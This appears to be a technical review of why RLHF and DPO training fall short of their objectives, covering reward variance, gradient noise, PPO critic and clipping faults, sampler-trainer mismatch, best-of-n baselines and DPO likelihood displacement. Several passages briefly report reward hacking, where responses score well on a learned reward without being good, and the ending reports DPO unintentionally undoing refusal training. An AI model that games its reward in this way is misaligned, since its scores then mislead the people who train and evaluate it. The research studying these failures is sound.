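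The bound gives a minimum training time, and real training may be much slower. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand multiplies the minimum time by ten, but on the toy prompt, with D fixed and p small, it multiplies the actual time by about a thousand.

A perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks every pair of responses correctly, can still make training arbitrarily slow, because it can give almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided it scores one good response far above the rest. For this comparison, they assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every response. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking.

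The KL penalty makes the result harder to interpret because compressing the scores then changes the optimal policy as well as the speed of optimisation. Without the penalty, it would change only the speed. On the toy prompt with beta = 1, reducing the reward difference from 1.39 to 0.1 would lower the exact solution from p = 0.5 to p = 0.22. Some of the missing improvement would then be part of the objective gap.

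To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, the same model Zhang and Ranganath used. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and to label the preference pairs. They then trained five reward models, each on a different mix of pairs sampled from the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true scores while preserving their order. After putting the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

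| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
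| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were compressed, raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Zhang and Ranganath's oracle runs had a similar result, although extra noise in the oracle's scores may explain theirs.

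The correlations are less informative than they look because the five trained models rank in the same order on variance and on accuracy with the policy's responses. Only the artificial sixth model separates the two properties. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model can still make training slow, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. The true reward levelled off sooner when training used a learned reward model than when it used the true reward itself, and it could then fall because of reward hacking, where responses score well without being good. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The best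 reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy.

### Noise in the gradient estimate

Small gradients cannot explain all of Zhang and Ranganath's results. A model that barely changes should roughly tie with the model it started from, but 19 of their 72 models had a win rate below 50%. Noise is a more plausible cause, since each update is estimated from a limited number of sampled responses.

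REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates the gradient by multiplying the reward of each sampled response by the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose we add 10 to both rewards on the toy prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. At p = 0.2, a sampled B gives a gradient estimate of +9.1 for the logit, and a sampled A gives −2.0. These estimates average to the correct gradient of 0.22, but their standard deviation is 4.4. If we subtract the average reward before multiplying, the estimates become +0.89 and +0.06. Their average is still 0.22, and their standard deviation falls to 0.33.

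The subtracted number is called a baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a baseline adds no bias if it does not depend on the sampled response. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much a baseline helped its own training method and found that the benefit was largest with few samples per prompt.

Even with the right baseline, the model may rarely sample good responses. If it samples the good response B with probability p = 0.001, it takes about 1,000 samples for the average push to be as large as its standard error, compared with two or three at p = 0.2. At p = 0.001, a group of eight samples contains no B 99% of the time. *h1* (2025) derives the same relationship for tasks with many steps, where the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the number of samples multiplied by the chance of completing the whole task. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proposes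 choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty, because prompts the model always or never gets right contribute no gradient.

GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, which offsets a small D but only partly offsets a small p. With the exact standard deviation, the gradient on the toy prompt would be √(p(1 − p)), which is still about 16 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) finds that the level of noise, which classical analyses often assume has a fixed limit, also varies with the policy's parameters and over the course of training. A learning rate that works at one stage may therefore be too high at another.

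### PPO's value function

PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the value function or critic, which predicts the final reward from each unfinished response. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome after it was than the critic had predicted, and PPO raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. Errors in the critic's predictions therefore cause errors in the update.

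In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced one kind of collapse to two common settings. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained only on complete responses and gives lower scores to incomplete ones. The predicted value therefore rises as the response gets longer, and the early tokens get undeserved credit for the rise. In these runs, the responses became shorter and the results got worse. PPO's usual settings also shrink the final reward by 5% for each token back from the end of the response, so the critic's target 100 tokens before the end includes only 0.6% of that reward.

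Yuan and colleagues corrected two faults in PPO's settings by training the critic in advance and no longer shrinking the reward in the critic's targets. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Shrinking the reward matters much less when responses are short.

A subtler fault remains when the reward does not shrink. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the true value of unfinished answers by completing each one many times. The chance of success often jumped or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat. Part of their explanation is that every token in a response has the same training target, its final reward R. The critic's average squared error on that response then splits into two parts:

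(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions

The second part penalises any change in the prediction from one token to the next. Neighbouring tokens also produce almost identical updates, which pull their predictions closer together. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per response, its error fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

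With unlimited responses, the critic's loss is lowest when the critic predicts the true values, not when its predictions are flat. Flattening is therefore a second case of training that falls short of its own objective, this time inside the critic. A larger critic may not help, since *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the error did not fall reliably with model size and depended heavily on the random seed. According to *DVPO* (2025), noisy rewards worsen the problem by adding noise to the critic's gradients.

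GRPO and RLOO avoid these problems by using the average score of a group of responses as the baseline. They also save memory by dropping the critic, which is usually as large as the policy. But they give every token in a response the same credit, so training makes a sound opening less likely if the response later goes wrong. This does less harm in shorter responses. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that a learned value function has clear benefits on long reasoning tasks once developers have corrected its faults.

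### Stale samples and clipping

Generating responses is slow, so PPO and GRPO usually make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the responses no longer come from the current policy. Large systems also generate and train at the same time, which widens the gap between the policy that samples and the policy that learns. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats some gap as unavoidable in practice.

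Importance sampling exactly corrects for training on responses from a different policy. It weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. This ratio can be enormous for long responses. If every token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the whole response is about 21,000 times more likely, and that single sample can dominate the update.

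PPO and GRPO instead compute the ratio for each token and clip it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the probability of a good token has risen by 20%, that token contributes no further gradient until the next batch. Clipping prevents very large updates but slows the recovery of rare responses. If B's probability could rise by at most 20% per batch, it would need about five batches to go from 0.2 to 0.5, and about 34 to go from 0.001 to 0.5. Updates from other tokens can still push the probability past this limit. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, allows larger increases than decreases.

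Clipping seems to work well with old samples. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026), PPO and DAPO kept working on an arithmetic task when the sampling model received new parameters only once every 64 steps, but both collapsed when an up-to-date sampling model ran at reduced numerical precision.

### Loss of variety

As training makes some responses more likely, the policy's entropy (how varied its outputs are) tends to fall, which brings back the vanishing gradient. If a few unlucky updates leave the policy producing almost only one mediocre response, the reward variance drops and later updates become too small to correct the mistake.

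The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this, although its purpose includes preserving variety. On the toy prompt, the gradient of the penalised objective is

p(1 − p) · (D − β · (θ − θ_ref))

where θ_ref is the reference model's logit. The factor p(1 − p) weakens the penalty's pull as well as the reward's. Suppose noise has driven p from 0.2 down to 0.001, with beta = 1. The target is still p = 0.5 and the policy is now much further from it, but the push towards it is about 32 times weaker than at the start of training.

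An obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output. In their 2023 experiments on NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues tried three sizes of bonus, and the training reward fell from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01. There are so many possible responses that spreading probability more widely mostly makes bad ones more likely. Razin and colleagues also doubt that language models often become nearly deterministic over whole responses, so the more common danger may be a policy whose responses differ in wording but earn nearly the same reward.

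### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most large training systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The algorithm therefore updates a slightly different policy from the one that generated the responses.

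*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of this mismatch by building a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With REINFORCE and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with a standard sampler worked at first, but after step 280 the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching sampler, the reward rose to 0.753. GRPO runs on a smaller model showed the same contrast across three random seeds. The reward and the algorithm were the same in each comparison, so the objective can't have caused the collapse.

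SFT tolerates far larger differences between the model that produces the text and the model being trained, since developers routinely train one model on text from another. Marek and Ryabinin explain why reinforcement learning is more fragile. Suppose both toy responses earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the sampler answers B 20% of the time while the trainer gives B a probability of 19%. Without a baseline, the average gradient on the trainer's logit for B is 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01, which moves the trainer towards the sampler. The system then copies the new parameters to the sampler, where rounding again makes B slightly more likely than it is under the trainer. The probability of B keeps rising although B is no better than A. SFT avoids this loop because its source of text stays fixed.

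A baseline equal to the average reward would stop the drift in this example, but it does not fully stop it in longer responses, because the expected reward is above average after a promising opening and below average after a poor one. Marek and Ryabinin subtract the drift directly, which kept training stable at levels of mismatch that made most other methods collapse.

Importance sampling could also correct the mismatch, but it gives huge weights to rare tokens on which the two programs disagree sharply. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their component networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which networks a token passes through. For one such model, their bound on the error of the gradient estimate was more than 20 times higher with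 the exact correction than without it. They therefore cap the weights and accept some bias.

Researchers disagree about what causes the mismatch between training and inference. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame rounding in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. They collected 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. In FP16, training reached about 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Some of those differences may therefore have reflected how well each algorithm tolerated rounding errors.

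*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that rounding is only part of the cause, because the mismatch grows during training along with the noise in the gradient. The paper treats a sudden increase in response length as an early sign of instability, and lowering the learning rate at that point stabilised training without changing the number format. The two explanations are compatible if rounding starts the error and noisy updates amplify it.

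These mismatch experiments used mathematics and arithmetic tasks with checkable answers, often with responses thousands of tokens long. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over a whole response grows with its length, and Marek and Ryabinin had to exaggerate the mismatch to see clear differences within a few hundred steps. A short preference-tuning run with brief responses may therefore finish before the mismatch does any damage. Small reward variance and noisy gradients, however, can affect such a run from the first step.

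## What happens when only the optimiser is improved?

If optimisation is the main limit on RLHF, a better optimiser should produce a much better model from the same reward model and objective. Several groups have tested this. On preference tasks, win rates rose by anywhere from almost nothing to 32 percentage points, and the largest gain came where the original PPO run had gone badly wrong. In one experiment, two runs that scored higher on the objective produced far worse text.

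### Best-of-n as a yardstick

An optimiser is easier to judge if we know what a perfect one would achieve. Best-of-n sampling comes close to providing that standard because it has no gradient updates that could go wrong.

Two short formulas describe the result. Suppose no two responses have the same reward, and give each response a rank q, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. The rank of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the highest of n such ranks, which averages n/(n + 1). This is also its win rate over the reference model if the reward model acts as the judge. Selection multiplies a response's probability by n·q^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

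KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper limit on the KL divergence. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that n samples rarely contain a repeat. On the toy prompt, where repeats are common, the formula gives 0.64 for best-of-four, but the actual KL divergence is 0.36.

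The last column of the table gives the highest win rate any policy could reach at the same divergence, which follows from the exact solution for a KL-penalised win rate.

| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Best-of-n is therefore nearly optimal. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) explain in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that this is because best-of-n produces essentially the policy RLHF would learn if a particular increasing transformation were first applied to the reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a similar equivalence between best-of-n and the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning, in the limit where response length and n grow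 together.

Best-of-n sampling is a practical yardstick only for small KL divergences, since a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. The win rates in the table also assume a judge who always agrees with the reward model. Human judges are less predictable, which is partly why best-of-four won only 62% of the time on the toy prompt.

Trained policies tend to fall below this standard. Beirami and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which best-of-n had higher win rates than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same divergence. The objective could explain part of that gap, because the exact RLHF solution maximises average reward, not win rate, for a given divergence. Comparing average reward at equal KL divergence avoids this ambiguity. No policy can beat the exact solution on that measure, so if another method achieves a higher average reward than the trained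 policy, training must not have fully optimised the objective.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made such a comparison. Their method, best-of-n distillation, trains a model to give in one attempt the response that best-of-n would select. They show that, when ties are negligible, best-of-n is the exact solution of the usual RLHF objective with reward log q and beta = 1/(n − 1). For n = 16, a response of median quality becomes about 33,000 times less likely relative to the best response.

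Half of the training loss is SFT on the selected responses, and the other half is a policy gradient that uses the rank as its reward. Estimating the target for a large n takes a lot of compute, so the practical version repeatedly imitates best-of-two sampling from a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the imitation were perfect in every round, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024.

Sessa and colleagues compared BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE run at four values of beta from 0.001 to 1. BOND earned more reward than every REINFORCE run at the same KL divergence. Unless the difference is noise, REINFORCE had therefore not reached the optimum of its own objective. But BOND also changes the target, so its advantage does not come from the optimiser alone. Its reward depends only on ranks, so the gradient no longer vanishes when the reward model gives all the likely responses nearly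 equal scores.

Other groups have also trained models to imitate best-of-n sampling. Gui and colleagues combine SFT on the best of n responses with a loss that contrasts the best response with the worst. In their experiments, the resulting model had a high win rate and other aspects of its text changed little. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) instead minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the best-of-n distribution.

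*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of imitation can make a model at most as good as best-of-n applied to the starting model. It describes a newer approach that still uses best-of-n after training and trains the model to generate a good set of candidates. This also changes the objective, so a cleaner test of the optimiser has to keep the objective fixed.

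### Changing PPO's settings

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, came closer to that. They started from an ordinary version of PPO with 64 responses per batch and added three changes, one on top of another:

- advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard average and spread;
- a larger batch, which averages out more of the noise in the gradient;
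- a moving reference model, which slowly follows the policy instead of staying fixed.

They tested the changes on the Anthropic comparisons (HH) with Llama-2-7B and on APPS, a set of programming problems, with CodeLlama-34B. For HH, the table gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. For APPS, it gives the share of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

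| Version | HH score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On HH, ordinary PPO achieved 94% of the total improvement, and all three changes together added only 0.012. Ordinary PPO already scored higher than DPO (0.611) and an iterative version of DPO trained on the model's own responses (0.678), so better settings had almost no influence on which method scored highest.

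On the programming problems, ordinary PPO left the model far worse than before training, while PPO with better settings made it better than both the SFT model and repeated DPO, which solved 34.2% of the introductory problems. The reward was whether a program passed its tests, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the initial failure. Correct programs are rare among a model's samples, which makes the gradient noisy and probably explains why larger batches helped so much.

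The programming results are weaker evidence about preference learning. They use a different kind of reward, and solving a problem in one of five attempts depends on how varied the attempts are as well as on the average reward that PPO maximises. The moving reference also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point. Without the moving reference, the gain on HH from better optimisation is 0.010. The study's table gives one figure per setting and no spread between seeds, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

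### Replacing PPO with a simpler algorithm

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) reported much larger gains. They argued that PPO's critic and clipping are meant to control unstable updates, which are rare in fine-tuning. After pretraining and SFT, a language model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible next words, so its updates are fairly stable from the start.

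Two experiments with PPO supported this argument. The first varied lambda, which controls how far PPO relies on the critic's predictions instead of the reward that a response finally receives. Training reward rose as PPO relied less on the critic. The second removed clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and this did no harm.

Ahmadian and colleagues then compared whole algorithms on HH and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts to summarise. For each combination of dataset and starting model, all the algorithms used the same reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the summaries in TL;DR and the preferred responses in HH.

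| Algorithm | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a critic, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

REINFORCE beat PPO by 3 to 23 points, and RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32. The table suggests that dropping PPO's clipping and reliance on predicted rewards helped, as did RLOO's baseline, and that treating the whole response as one decision, as REINFORCE does, made little difference compared with a token-by-token policy gradient.

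RLOO also uses more computing power per step, since it generates two or four responses where REINFORCE generates one. But going from two responses to four raised the average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, so extra samples are unlikely to account for all of RLOO's lead.

The 32-point gain on Llama-7B reflects PPO's failure as much as RLOO's success. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. Earlier experiments on long reasoning showed that a badly initialised critic can shorten responses in this way, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not trace the cause in this case. Judges may also favour longer answers for their length, which would exaggerate the difference in quality.

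The smaller gains are less certain. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone, so REINFORCE's three-point lead on TL;DR could be due to chance. The main results omit variation between training seeds, which would add to the uncertainty.

### Comparisons between newer algorithms

The differences are much smaller between algorithms that all work reasonably well. *REINFORCE++* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against one Bradley–Terry reward model, itself trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. The study's own method, which sampled one response per prompt and normalised advantages across the whole batch, had a final score of 46.7, while GRPO, which sampled four responses per prompt and normalised within each group, had 46.8.

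GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster, which *REINFORCE++* interprets as a sign of reward hacking. The final scores were equal, which suggests that GRPO moved further from the reference model for no benefit, but not that its responses were worse. If the learned reward was also the same, GRPO would be the worse optimiser of a KL-penalised objective.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, replaced PPO's policy gradient with a regression. Their algorithm, KLQ, treats the log ratio between the policy and the reference model as part of a prediction of future reward, and trains that prediction to match the rewards that responses receive. On Pythia-1B, with existing reward models for TL;DR and HH, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards and similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences to noise. The default settings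 had been tuned for PPO, so KLQ may have had room to improve.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses on both datasets at every penalty strength tested. If that result is real, two optimisers can reach the same learned reward and still produce responses of different quality. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the standard error is about nine percentage points, and Brown and colleagues lacked the resources for many repeated runs.

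The close results are less surprising because algorithms with different names and loss functions can be equivalent. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which places many alignment methods in one framework, finds that one of its online methods with a squared loss is equivalent to RLOO.

### Are the gains large enough to support the claim?

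Zhang and Ranganath claimed that optimisation success matters more than the target distribution. In their experiment, moving from the worst beta to the best raised the average win rate by six to seven points. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, replacing PPO with RLOO raised the win rate by 10 to 32 points with the same reward model. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and competitors differed, but it shows that the choice of optimiser can matter at least as much as an important choice about the objective.

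How much a better optimiser helps depends heavily on the quality of the original PPO run. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's early summarisation work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and documented more than 20 details that affect the result. For example, they turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout changes the model's probabilities from one calculation to the next, so PPO would measure a change in the policy before any update.

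Huang and colleagues' best PPO run on Pythia-6.9B beat the human-written summaries in TL;DR nearly 80% of the time. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment with the same base model and dataset, PPO won 67.6% of the time and RLOO won 77.9%. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4, and their figure is the best of several runs. Even so, the result suggests that careful PPO can match RLOO and that much of RLOO's advantage came from a weak PPO baseline.

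The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Zhang and Ranganath made. A poor optimiser can reduce performance more than many choices of objective do, and their own PPO set-up may well have been poor. But once PPO works properly, changing the algorithm has brought gains of at most a few points, often within the noise. The remaining algorithms could perform similarly because they all fall short of the optimum in the same way. BOND's lead over REINFORCE in reward at equal divergence suggests that some of them do fall short.

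### Higher reward or better responses?

In most of these experiments, the learned reward and independent measures of quality improved together. Ahmadian and colleagues found that algorithms with higher test rewards generally had higher win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, although they did not study what happens when training goes too far. Xu and colleagues measured their gains on HH with a reward model that PPO had never trained against, and their programming gains with real tests.

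The clearest exception comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. With beta = 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, but the reward model scored their responses so highly that they still did better on the penalised objective. GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

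An experimenter who ran only one seed could have concluded either that PPO worked at this size or that it ruined the model. Accuracy on human preferences had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the four reward models of this size, so it did little to predict such different outcomes. The seeds also applied to SFT and reward modelling, so randomness in PPO may not account for all of the variation.

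The reward models help explain why only the smallest policies failed in this way. At 1 billion parameters, they matched GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing. A better optimiser could not have fixed that, and might have led more runs to the same bad result. At 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, agreement rose to 73% and 77%, and the trained models' win rates also rose with size under the same PPO settings.

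## Why does DPO often miss the solution of its own objective?

DPO avoids most of the difficulties of reinforcement learning because it needs no critic and no sampling during training, and its loss usually falls smoothly. Yet models trained with DPO often rank responses differently than the exact solution of their objective would, and some become less likely to give the responses that judges preferred.

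### How DPO weights each pair

For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, define a model's margin as log(π(w|x)/π(l|x)). Let m be the policy's margin minus the reference model's margin. The DPO loss on the pair is then −log σ(βm), and a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−βm) · (∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x))

The bracketed term makes w more likely relative to l, and the factor in front of it sets how strongly. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first m = 0 and every pair has the same weight, σ(0) = 0.5. The weight shrinks as m grows.

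This weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on whether it ranks the pair correctly. It can therefore shrink while the ranking is still wrong, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) calls premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin is −1. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but m = 2, so the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

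The size of the DPO gradient also differs between prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that it is small for prompts where preferences among the model's responses vary little, much as low reward variance limits the gradient in reinforcement learning.

### What it takes to reverse a ranking

If the reference model makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, their log-probabilities differ by c nats. A gap of 20 nats makes the rejected response 485 million times as likely, but over a 200-token response it averages only 0.1 nats per token.

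The policy ranks the pair correctly only when m exceeds c. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on the loss, which must fall below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall from 0.693 to below 0.127, and by then its gradient with respect to m is less than a quarter of its initial size. With c = 100, the loss must fall below 0.000045.

The exact solution does not always reverse the ranking either. If a share α of judges prefers w, the margin in the exact solution is

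log(α/(1 − α))/β − c

This is positive only if α exceeds σ(βc), which is 88% in the example. If 80% of judges prefer w, a perfectly trained model still makes l about 460 times as likely as w. A model can therefore rank responses wrongly even when optimisation succeeds.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solved the training equation for a single pair whose labels all favour w. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, their solution implies that reversing the ranking takes a time proportional to (e^(βc) + βc − 1)/β². For c = 20, this gives:

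| β | Loss needed to reverse the ranking | Agreement needed for the exact solution to reverse it | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000002 | almost 100% | 485 million |
| 0.1 | 0.127 | 88% | 839 |
| 0.01 | 0.598 | 55% | 4,214 |

Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 gives an exact solution that follows almost any majority preference, but training takes five times as long to reverse the model's ranking of this pair because each update is smaller. The Adam optimiser changes these times because it rescales the updates.

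Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so w appears to win every time. Increasing m then always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. The single-pair equation predicts that the margin will grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of training time. When Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, the DPO margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. IPO, a variant with a squared loss and a finite target, stayed near its predicted margin of 5.

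Contradictory labels should give DPO a finite target too. In a smaller experiment, the final margin fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64 when 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels were wrong. The margins with wrong labels are still about four times what the formula predicts for β = 0.1, and Xu and colleagues had to fit a scaling constant to match them. DPO can therefore end up above or below its predicted margin, so a large average margin does not mean training has solved the objective.

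### How far trained models fall short

Chen and colleagues used the formula for the exact solution to calculate an ideal ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a perfectly optimised model would rank correctly. They compared it with the actual accuracy of four public models on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. The models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, while the ideal was 93% to 99% at the median of the β values tried. After a correction for response length, the models scored 53% or 54%, against an ideal of 73% to 98%.

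Optimisation accounts for only part of this gap. The ideal assumes that training used the true preference probabilities for these pairs, whereas the models had to generalise from other data. The calculation also treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, which raises the ideal. Two of the models, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, were trained with RLHF, so their results provide little evidence about DPO.

Better evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tracked the training pairs themselves during DPO runs on the Anthropic comparisons (HH). They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with three random seeds each. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

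Many more rankings changed later, but by then the validation loss was rising. A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss therefore accepts an optimisation gap on the training pairs to avoid a larger estimation gap.

Ranking accuracy stops tracking win rate once a model has moved far from the reference, so correcting more rankings would not necessarily produce a better model. Chen and colleagues saw this in ordinary DPO training and when they varied the strength of the reference term in the loss. Their condition on the loss can still help find difficult pairs before training, since it needs only β and the reference model's probabilities. The hardest pairs tended to be long, and the easy ones had less ambiguous preferences.

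### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall even if the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one declines faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be harmless paraphrases or may mean the opposite.

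The effect appeared even with a single training prompt and one-word answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Conflicts between training examples could not have caused this, because there was only one example.

The cause is how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and scores each next word by multiplying the hidden state by that word's vector. DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

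Suppose the first number in each vector represents disagreement and the second represents emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the DPO direction is (−0.5, −1), which reduces disagreement although both training answers express it. If the model starts with probabilities of 70% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 25% for "Yes", a step of size one changes them to 50%, 1% and 49%. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 49 times as likely as "Never", up from 14 times, but the probability of "Yes" has almost doubled.

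For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's hidden states. They add up the hidden states for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, sorted by score. In every model, training on the higher-scoring groups led to more displacement. Edit distance, a simpler similarity measure from an earlier study, did not predict displacement.

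Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often by training it with DPO on pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate on those training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering increased refusals more.

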